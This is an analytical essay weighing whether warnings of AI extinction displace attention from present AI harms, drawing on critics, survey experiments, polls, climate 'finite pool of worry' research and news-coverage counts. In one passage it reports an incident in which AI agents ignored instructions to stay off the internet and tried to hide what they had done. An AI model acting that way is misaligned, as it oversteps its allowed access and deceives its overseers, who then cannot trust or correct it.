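Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that companies might benefit from warning about catastrophe. Fixing existing problems takes staff and money, and warning about a hypothetical danger costs far less. Investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics teams. Calo expected efforts to prevent extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. The warnings could also be good advertising, because they imply that the companies' products are powerful enough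 to end the world. Calo thought most of the people he knew who had signed such warnings were genuinely worried, but his argument does not require them to be insincere.

Critics made similar accusations again in 2026. In September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. In June, Anthropic had published a report on self-improving AI. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called this kind of publicity "doom trolling" and compared it to a Ford announcement about pickup trucks bursting into flames. Critics on the left also use the word "criti-hype," which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps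 the companies that sell it.

Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which counts against the advertising theory. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) The paper also cites whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. That complaint supports the paper's case less than it seems to, because a company might gladly talk about vague future dangers while hiding specific evidence of current ones.

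Companies can also benefit from the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on the illusion of existential risk, is a vice president at Google. Their jobs don't make them wrong, but a critic who dismisses Altman's warnings because of his financial interests should be equally suspicious of Clegg's reassurances.

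Whether a warning serves AI companies depends mostly on how people respond to it. A series of workshops would suit companies such as OpenAI, but some politicians want restrictions that would seriously hinder them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

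### Governments and the "visibility gap"

Other critics are more concerned with what governments choose to discuss than with public opinion. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) complained that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and a set of G7 talks had put speculative catastrophes ahead of well-documented harms. They called this a "visibility gap."

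One review covered 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models, found by searching databases and following citations. It sorted the dangers into 14 categories, according to whether they affected individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination.

The review shows that researchers had documented present harms at length. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count how much time the summit or the G7 spent on each subject, so they could not measure the gap. Their database search also ended in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, which was too early to show whether the statement distracted researchers.

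Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers, just as climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss. This reply is only partly convincing, because voice-cloning scams and biased software cross borders too.

The research group AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that both hopeful and fearful talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, makes the technology seem inevitable. It says this talk also gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while current systems affect their citizens.

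A New York Times opinion essay from May 2026, *Progressives Are Listening to the Wrong People on A.I.*, raised the related question of whom legislators hear from. It advised progressives in Washington to consult developers, engineers, analysts and small business owners, who know from daily use what AI can and cannot do. It also urged them to support tech workers protesting their employers' military contracts. But the essay argued that the left should take the technology's potential danger seriously, so it was more a complaint about executives' influence than a case against worrying about the future.

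### How much attention does catastrophe deserve?

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to how much they dominate. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this exchange breaks down when people rank causes by expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

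An invented example shows the critics' concern. Suppose one program would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would certainly save 10,000 lives. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the first program saves 8,000 lives on average, so the second is better. But if we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future, the first saves about 100 million, and almost no improvement to the second could make up the difference. Loi and colleagues conclude that this way of reasoning "is designed to override" concern for the present.

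Critics also doubt the probabilities given for catastrophe, which come from personal judgment and not from repeated trials such as coin flips. They suspect that people who rely on these probabilities neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat to human survival.

Richards and colleagues made a similar objection by comparing fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They noted that an asteroid could also wipe us out, but governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because it is so improbable.

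These are good objections to acting on tiny probabilities, but many campaigners think the probability is large. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher behind September's warning, put it at 10 percent. Ten percent of 8 billion people is 800 million, so anyone who believes him has ample reason to worry without counting future generations. His figure, too, is a personal judgment and may be far too high, but the disagreement is then about how likely catastrophe is, and the mathematics of the distant future matters little.

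*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a skeptical philosophy paper, says that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than they seem, it becomes more attractive to work on AI's immediate harms, and also on poverty, global health and climate change.

Recent events have weakened one argument for skepticism. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that no AI had yet shown the kinds of behavior a catastrophe would require, such as strategic misalignment, in which a system pursues its own aims against its makers' wishes. It concluded that people should become more doubtful about catastrophe. Seven months later, in the OpenAI hacking incident, the agents ignored instructions to stay off the internet and tried to hide what they had done. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but by the same reasoning, people should now become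 somewhat less doubtful.

In Jacobin, Leigh Phillips acknowledges that many predictions of doom have failed, including those about overpopulation and tiny self-copying robots, but points out that a wolf does eventually come in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

### Do the two causes really compete?

Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument by breaking it down differently. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, a corporate focus on future risks, and laws aimed at future AI. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

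Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. Critics could take this as evidence that fear attracts investors, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

They conclude that most of the argument lacks evidence. But their version of the argument leaves out the premise that attention is limited, which the essay by Richards and colleagues depends on. They reply to that premise only briefly, partly by citing indicators that the researcher Erich Grunewald collected in 2023.

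Campaigns about catastrophic risk and campaigns about present harms may not compete. Someone who learns that AI could help make a biological weapon has no reason to conclude that hiring software is fair, and may well trust AI companies less about everything. In survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Many safeguards also help against both kinds of danger. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover both a biased medical system and an escaped agent.

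The philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we shouldn't care about both present harms and possible catastrophes, since regulators will have to deal with both anyway. A policy group including Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, also said that present harms and uncertain future dangers both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

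Present harms and catastrophic risks may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, even without superintelligence. A longtime antiwar and antiracism activist wrote in Common Dreams that the race to build more powerful AI is the most urgent threat humanity faces, partly because AI already gives governments new means of surveillance and companies new power over workers.

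Calo anticipated the suggestion that we could attend to both catastrophic risks and present harms. "In theory, we can," he wrote, but in practice "money and attention are finite." He is right about some decisions, such as who receives a foundation's last grant of the year.

Some policies also conflict. Restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but Richards and colleagues warn that it could also hinder efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that priorities can also differ. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may help with present harms but do little about existential risk. The third premise is therefore true of some grants and laws, but these examples do not show that it holds generally.

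### Would present harms have received the help?

Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, health care and criminal justice among the harms AI already causes. These harms fall most heavily on people with little power to resist them, so many critics see any loss of attention to them as an injustice. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that we do not need to wait for a catastrophe to see the damage.

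Still, losing press coverage or funding hurts people only if it would have led to something useful. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an objection to AI ethics called the scoping argument, in which engineers complain that criticism of whole social systems often produces recommendations they cannot turn into changes to software. If they are right, more money for such work might achieve less than its supporters hope.

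But this is no reason to neglect harms that have simple remedies. For example, a police department doesn't need to wait for broader social change to stop arresting people based only on a facial recognition match.

### The same complaint in reverse

People who worry about catastrophe sometimes make the opposite accusation, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller, current problems derailed efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in his camp have dismissed ethicists' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues." Others deny that catastrophic risk gets more resources than present harms.

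Critics complain partly because a long list of dangers lets opponents choose which one to attack. If a campaigner warns about five dangers, a hostile senator can ridicule the weakest and ignore the rest. Some also argued in 2025 that officials in the Trump administration had come to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with campaigns against bias. If so, the concern about bias made those officials less receptive to warnings of catastrophe.

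Some campaigners add that halting the development of more powerful AI would prevent many new harms of every kind, whereas making a chatbot less racist would not stop a superintelligence and might even make people more comfortable with building one. This is a fair point about future systems, but a halt would not help applicants whom existing software has already rejected.

A version of this complaint also exists on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing commentators who dismiss advanced AI as a fantasy have given up the chance to influence it. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, calls for both fear and aggressive regulation.

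The two accusations are hard to reconcile. If catastrophe and present harms were competing only with each other for a fixed amount of attention, one would gain whatever the other lost. Both could lose attention only if something else were gaining it, such as the companies' promises of growth and new cures, and then each camp would be wrong to blame the other.

### What would settle the argument?

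Each premise calls for different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and attention are limited | Totals for AI stay flat as warnings of catastrophe spread | The warnings bring in new donors, reporters and legislators |
| Catastrophe gets more than it deserves | Better evidence lowers estimates of the risk, or more spending does little to reduce it | Better evidence raises the estimates, and the spending prevents serious incidents |
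| Present harms lose what catastrophe gains | Donors and committees that take up catastrophe cut back on present harms, while similar ones do not | Those that take up catastrophe do as much about present harms as similar ones, or more |
| People suffer because of the loss | A canceled program would have prevented identifiable harm | The lost money or coverage would have changed little |

The comparison with similar donors and committees is the hardest evidence to get, because few foundations explain which grants they decided against. On the second premise, researchers can narrow disagreement about probabilities, but people will still differ over how much future generations should count.

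The claim that warnings serve companies needs to be tested separately, and lobbying records would be better evidence than speeches. Calo's suspicion would look well founded if a company warned about extinction in public while privately opposing strict rules on both catastrophic and present dangers. If the company instead supported binding limits that would cost it money, it would be much harder to believe that its warnings were advertising.

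## Do warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms?

Warnings of catastrophe do not seem to make people much less concerned about present AI harms. In the most direct test, headlines about existential threats made catastrophe seem more plausible but did not consistently change how people rated harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. However, participants could express concern about every harm at once, and research on climate change suggests that people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry.

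### Three experiments with headlines

If the distraction argument holds for individuals, someone who has just read about extinction should take biased software less seriously than someone who has not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 different people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the samples were balanced between men and women and across political views.

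One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a few opening lines. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

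The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected each rating. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance, so the table gives the p-values they adjusted for this. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
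| Catastrophe: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
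| Present harms: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative, but it is the largest in magnitude and narrowly misses statistical significance. Critics would predict this result, since people may see a biased hiring program as less serious after reading about the end of the world, even if they think it just as likely.

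The third experiment did not replicate that result. Its unadjusted p-values imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings of either impact or likelihood by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The two experiments' estimates for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. In the second experiment, half the participants were British, and each person rated one statement about present harms instead of several. Either difference might explain the gap.

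In the first experiment, by contrast, people who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, treats this pattern as the general rule. The third experiment supports it only weakly, because the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

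In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were comparing human extinction with job losses. Perhaps they judged each outcome without comparing it to the other, in which case the impact ratings are a poor guide to their priorities. The three main questions measured perceived capability, likelihood and impact. None measured worry, although University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks.

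### Making people choose

Five headlines are very little exposure. By 2024 most participants had probably come across a year of warnings about extinction, including the pause letter and the extinction statement. If those warnings had already changed people's priorities, a few more headlines would have made little difference, and the control group would have been affected too.

The experiments also did not test what happens when catastrophe headlines replace news about present harms, because the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction might take the place of one about voice-cloning fraud.

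Most importantly, participants could give every danger a ten, and nobody had to divide a budget among them. Hoes and Gilardi asked for some rankings in the first two experiments, but the article gives no estimates for them, and ranking one danger below another doesn't require giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, fairly concludes that the results count against a simple version of the claim that catastrophic warnings distract individuals, but leave open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

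In a better experiment, participants could give more to one cause only by giving less to another. Researchers could send several thousand people a short daily news digest for six weeks, varying one story by group. One group would read about AI catastrophe, another about present AI harms, and a third about something unrelated, such as football. A week after the last digest, each participant would divide $100 among charities working on catastrophic AI risk, present AI harms and causes unrelated to AI, knowing that the researchers would actually donate the money for some participants' choices.

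These invented results show what the researchers could learn.

| Average division of $100 | Catastrophic AI risk | Present AI harms | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated stories | $15 | $25 | $60 |
| Catastrophe stories, with displacement | $30 | $10 | $60 |
| Catastrophe stories, no effect on present harms | $30 | $25 | $45 |
| Catastrophe stories, with crowding in | $30 | $30 | $40 |

The last column is essential because, if people could give only to the two AI causes, the experiment would show displacement whatever they thought. The researchers could also measure attention by letting participants choose which articles to read at the end. Foundations and legislators may choose differently from ordinary people, so the experiment would be worth repeating with grant officers and congressional staff.

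### An hour of persuasion at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

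The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so the median could only move by a whole range. Most people (61 percent) did not change their answer.

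Newcomers changed their minds the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Support for the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, already at 93 percent, rose to 96 percent.

This audience was unusual, since people who attend a talk about everyone dying are presumably more open to the idea than most. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent, though that question did not include the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded.

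There was also no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. People who answered only one of the surveys might have reacted differently. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk.

Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms, so their survey is not evidence for or against displacement. But an hour of argument moved a sympathetic audience by six percentage points, which suggests that five headlines were unlikely to change anyone's priorities. It would have been useful to ask about fraud or biased software before and after the talk.

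### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Climate researchers have argued about a similar problem for two decades. Weber (2006) warned in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that making global warming more vivid could reduce concern about other dangers, because people may have a limited capacity for worry. This "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is close to a psychological version of the distraction argument.

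Weber's main evidence came from a study in which she and two colleagues asked farmers in Argentina to plan their crops in two scenarios and rate various worries from 0 to 10. In the second scenario, which included a forecast of a bad season, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5. But the farmers might have lost interest in politics just from repeating the exercise, and Weber mentions no farmers who repeated it without the forecast.

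COVID-19 was a much larger test, because a new and frightening danger arrived everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The survey had four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even in lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, while 33 percent thought the opposite.

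But attention to climate change fell. Before the pandemic, 0.145 percent of British tweets with a known location contained the word "climate." From March to August 2020, only 0.064 percent did.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. They tracked news coverage, tweets, and people's own reports of their attention and worries. As COVID-19 took up more attention, climate change got less, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that attention may be finite, but that there is only limited evidence that worry is.

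Some studies, however, suggest that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended this to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and again found less fear when the pandemic surged, though the effect weakened after 2020.

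Tweets are a weaker measure of worry than survey answers, because someone can post about hospitals and still be as afraid of floods as ever. The most anxious users may also have moved to the new subject, leaving calmer people to write about the climate. Tweets may still be a better guide than surveys to what politicians and journalists heard.

People can also stay worried about a problem while their support for acting on it falls. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less after messages that also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after messages about the climate alone. Weber described a related habit, which she called the single action bias, in which people who take one step against a danger often feel relieved and take no more. By analogy, someone who signs a petition to ban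 superintelligence might feel that they have dealt with AI and ignore a later petition about software used in hiring, without becoming any less worried about either problem.

The two kinds of AI danger are also more alike than COVID-19 and climate change are. The same companies are behind both catastrophic risk and many present harms, so distrust over one can easily spread to the other. That makes worry about one less likely to reduce worry about the other than in the climate studies. But the similarity may increase competition for attention if an editor wants only one story about AI that day.

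### What the polls add

These figures show that Americans have become more worried about AI in several ways. The first two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the third from Quinnipiac University (2026), the fourth from Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), and the last from Pew Research Center (2026). The third and fourth rows draw on the same Quinnipiac poll.

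| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Fear that AI will make their own job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) |

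Concern about both extinction and jobs has therefore grown, although the increase in concern about extinction was among liberals. Gallup (2026) also found growing concern about jobs. These trends don't show whether concern about fraud or biased software rose or fell.

Nearly all of the increase in Pew's figure came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and campaigners published the pause letter and the extinction statement. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. We can't tell from this how much of the increase was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT.

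Concern about jobs increased before the wave of warnings in September 2026, so the warnings can't have caused the increase. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of that month, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If talk of extinction had made everyday harms seem trivial, that figure should have dropped.

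When asked to choose, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. The question comes closer to forcing a trade-off than most poll questions, but it does not separate present harms from catastrophe. The first option would cover both a scammer with a cloned voice and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

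In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll has the same weakness as the headline experiments, because respondents could call both goals very important without giving anything up.

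When people can name only a few priorities, few choose AI concerns of any kind. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction chose other issues. Since that expectation had not made AI a priority for them, it is hard to see how it could have reduced their other concerns about AI.

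Warnings about present harms may recruit more people than warnings of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action, and tested alternatives on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. PauseAI grew suddenly in September 2026, after that test, so the difference may have narrowed.

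These trends don't rule out displacement. Better AI models could make people more afraid of both extinction and unemployment, even if each fear slightly reduced the other. The share of people expecting fewer jobs reached 70 percent. Without warnings of extinction, it might have reached 75 percent, which would mean the warnings displaced some concern about jobs, or only 65 percent, which would mean they added to it. As with funding, we don't know what would have happened without the warnings.

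Comparing liberals with conservatives could help estimate how much worry about extinction reduces concern about present harms. Since 2023, worry about AI ending humanity has grown by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If that worry reduces other worries, liberals' concern about jobs, fraud and bias should have grown more slowly than conservatives' over the same years. Researchers would have to account for everything else that has affected the two groups differently since then, including a change of president. The AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers. That gives no sign that liberals' concern has grown more slowly, but one poll can't show how either party's views have changed.

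## Have news coverage, research and lawmaking turned away from present harms?

Warnings about AI catastrophe have not clearly turned news outlets, researchers or lawmakers away from present harms. Some protections against those harms were weakened in 2025, but business lobbying and changes of government explain most of these setbacks better than the warnings do. The evidence is thinnest for the months since September 2026, when alarm about extinction surged.

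Institutions are a better place to look for displacement than opinion surveys, because editors and committees have to choose.

### An early test in 2023

In December 2023, about half a year after the extinction statement, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence that concern about catastrophic risk was drawing attention away from present harms. He had noticed that people on both sides were asserting their views without checking them. He said he was closer to the side that worries about catastrophe. He collected five indicators and considered each weak on its own.

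| Indicator | What he found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | A US executive order covered many present harms, but a British summit mostly discussed catastrophe | Half a year is a short time in lawmaking |
| Google searches | Little sign that interest in catastrophe reduced interest in present harms | Other events could have affected both |
| Followers on X | AI ethics advocates gained followers faster than before | People may have come for the quarrel |
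| Grants | Two large foundations kept funding AI ethics groups | Foundations plan grants many months ahead |
| Climate change | No clear sign that concern about warming had displaced concern about air pollution | Air pollution might have fallen faster otherwise |

The best evidence that concern about catastrophic risk had not displaced attention to present harms was the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. Yet she called the order "quite comprehensive." Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing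 one.

The best evidence that catastrophic risk drew attention away from present harms was the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organizers said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to addressing bias, misinformation and job losses. This division is sensible as long as those processes do address them.

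Grunewald used search data to estimate how interest in 14 topics changed when more people searched for existential risk from AI, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League went up, while searches for copyright and, to a small extent, "AI ethics" went down. Of those two declines, he named only copyright as a possible exception to the reassuring pattern.

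These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search. A televised debate between Bender and Geoffrey Hinton, for example, would have increased searches for her and for extinction on the same evening. Someone who looked her up may also have wanted to know why she disagreed with Hinton, and never have read about biased software. Searches for critics of the warnings are therefore an imperfect measure of attention to the harms those critics work on, and so are the figures for followers.

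### What the news covers

Complaints about news coverage grew louder after the warnings of September 2026. Until then, much of the backlash against AI had centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick was complaining that talk of doom had crowded out more immediate threats (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

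Older counts of news articles do not support the idea that extinction dominates coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned at least one harmful effect of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. An article could count under several headings.

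| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

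Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. If every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, those harms would have lost about one article in 14. Some catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, fall under content safety, but the two categories together make up only about 15 percent.

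These figures could be misleading for several reasons. The language model put about 15 percent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, and errors like these could distort the count for a category as small as existential risk. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many newspapers charge for access. They also counted a passing mention of extinction the same as an entire article about it, and gave no extra weight to front pages. A total for nearly three years can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after the extinction statement.

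The same three researchers sorted a similar sample from six countries into different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In American articles, social, economic and environmental harms came first, at 37 percent, followed by deliberate misuse at 31 percent. Discrimination and toxic content was at 20 percent, as was AI system safety, failures and limitations. That last category covers both chatbots with weak safeguards and human extinction, so its share doesn't measure attention to catastrophe.

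Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning ones. But many of the right-leaning stories were about bias against conservatives, or about an image generator that drew the American founders as people of color. The left-leaning stories were more likely to describe a mortgage program that turned down applicants of color or a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a faulty face match. Frequent coverage of "bias" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that harms like wrongful arrest are getting much attention.

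In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. So in these samples, the outlets that wrote most about extinction did not write less about bias, at least as they used the word.

Two other studies give a similar impression, though neither measures displacement. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders reviewed 74 Swedish articles from the ChatGPT era and labeled 16 as mainly about ethics, ten about regulation, nine about risk and five about the labor market. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to state the moral of news stories from 12 outlets up to September 2024. The morals most typical of North American stories about AI included skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. At least the last three sound more like complaints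 about companies and their products than predictions of extinction. Most of this negativity reflected the general tone of North American news, which was more negative about other subjects than about AI.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, monitors media reports of harm from AI. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and found that some themes' share of coverage was growing while others' was shrinking. This is share displacement, so a theme with a shrinking share may still be getting more stories every year.

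The OECD notes that AI incidents as a whole also seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Growth in stories about product launches, investment and politics could explain the falling share as easily as growth in stories about extinction. The OECD's monitor also includes possible future harms, such as a December 2026 entry for a warning that advanced AI could cause a worldwide collapse in asset prices.

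Mollick may still be right about the autumn of 2026, which the counts by type of risk don't cover because they end two years earlier. Researchers could check by comparing the number of stories about voice-cloning fraud or hiring software in the ten weeks before and after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They would also need to know what the extra stories about extinction replaced.

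### Two research fields that seldom meet

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the analysts randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

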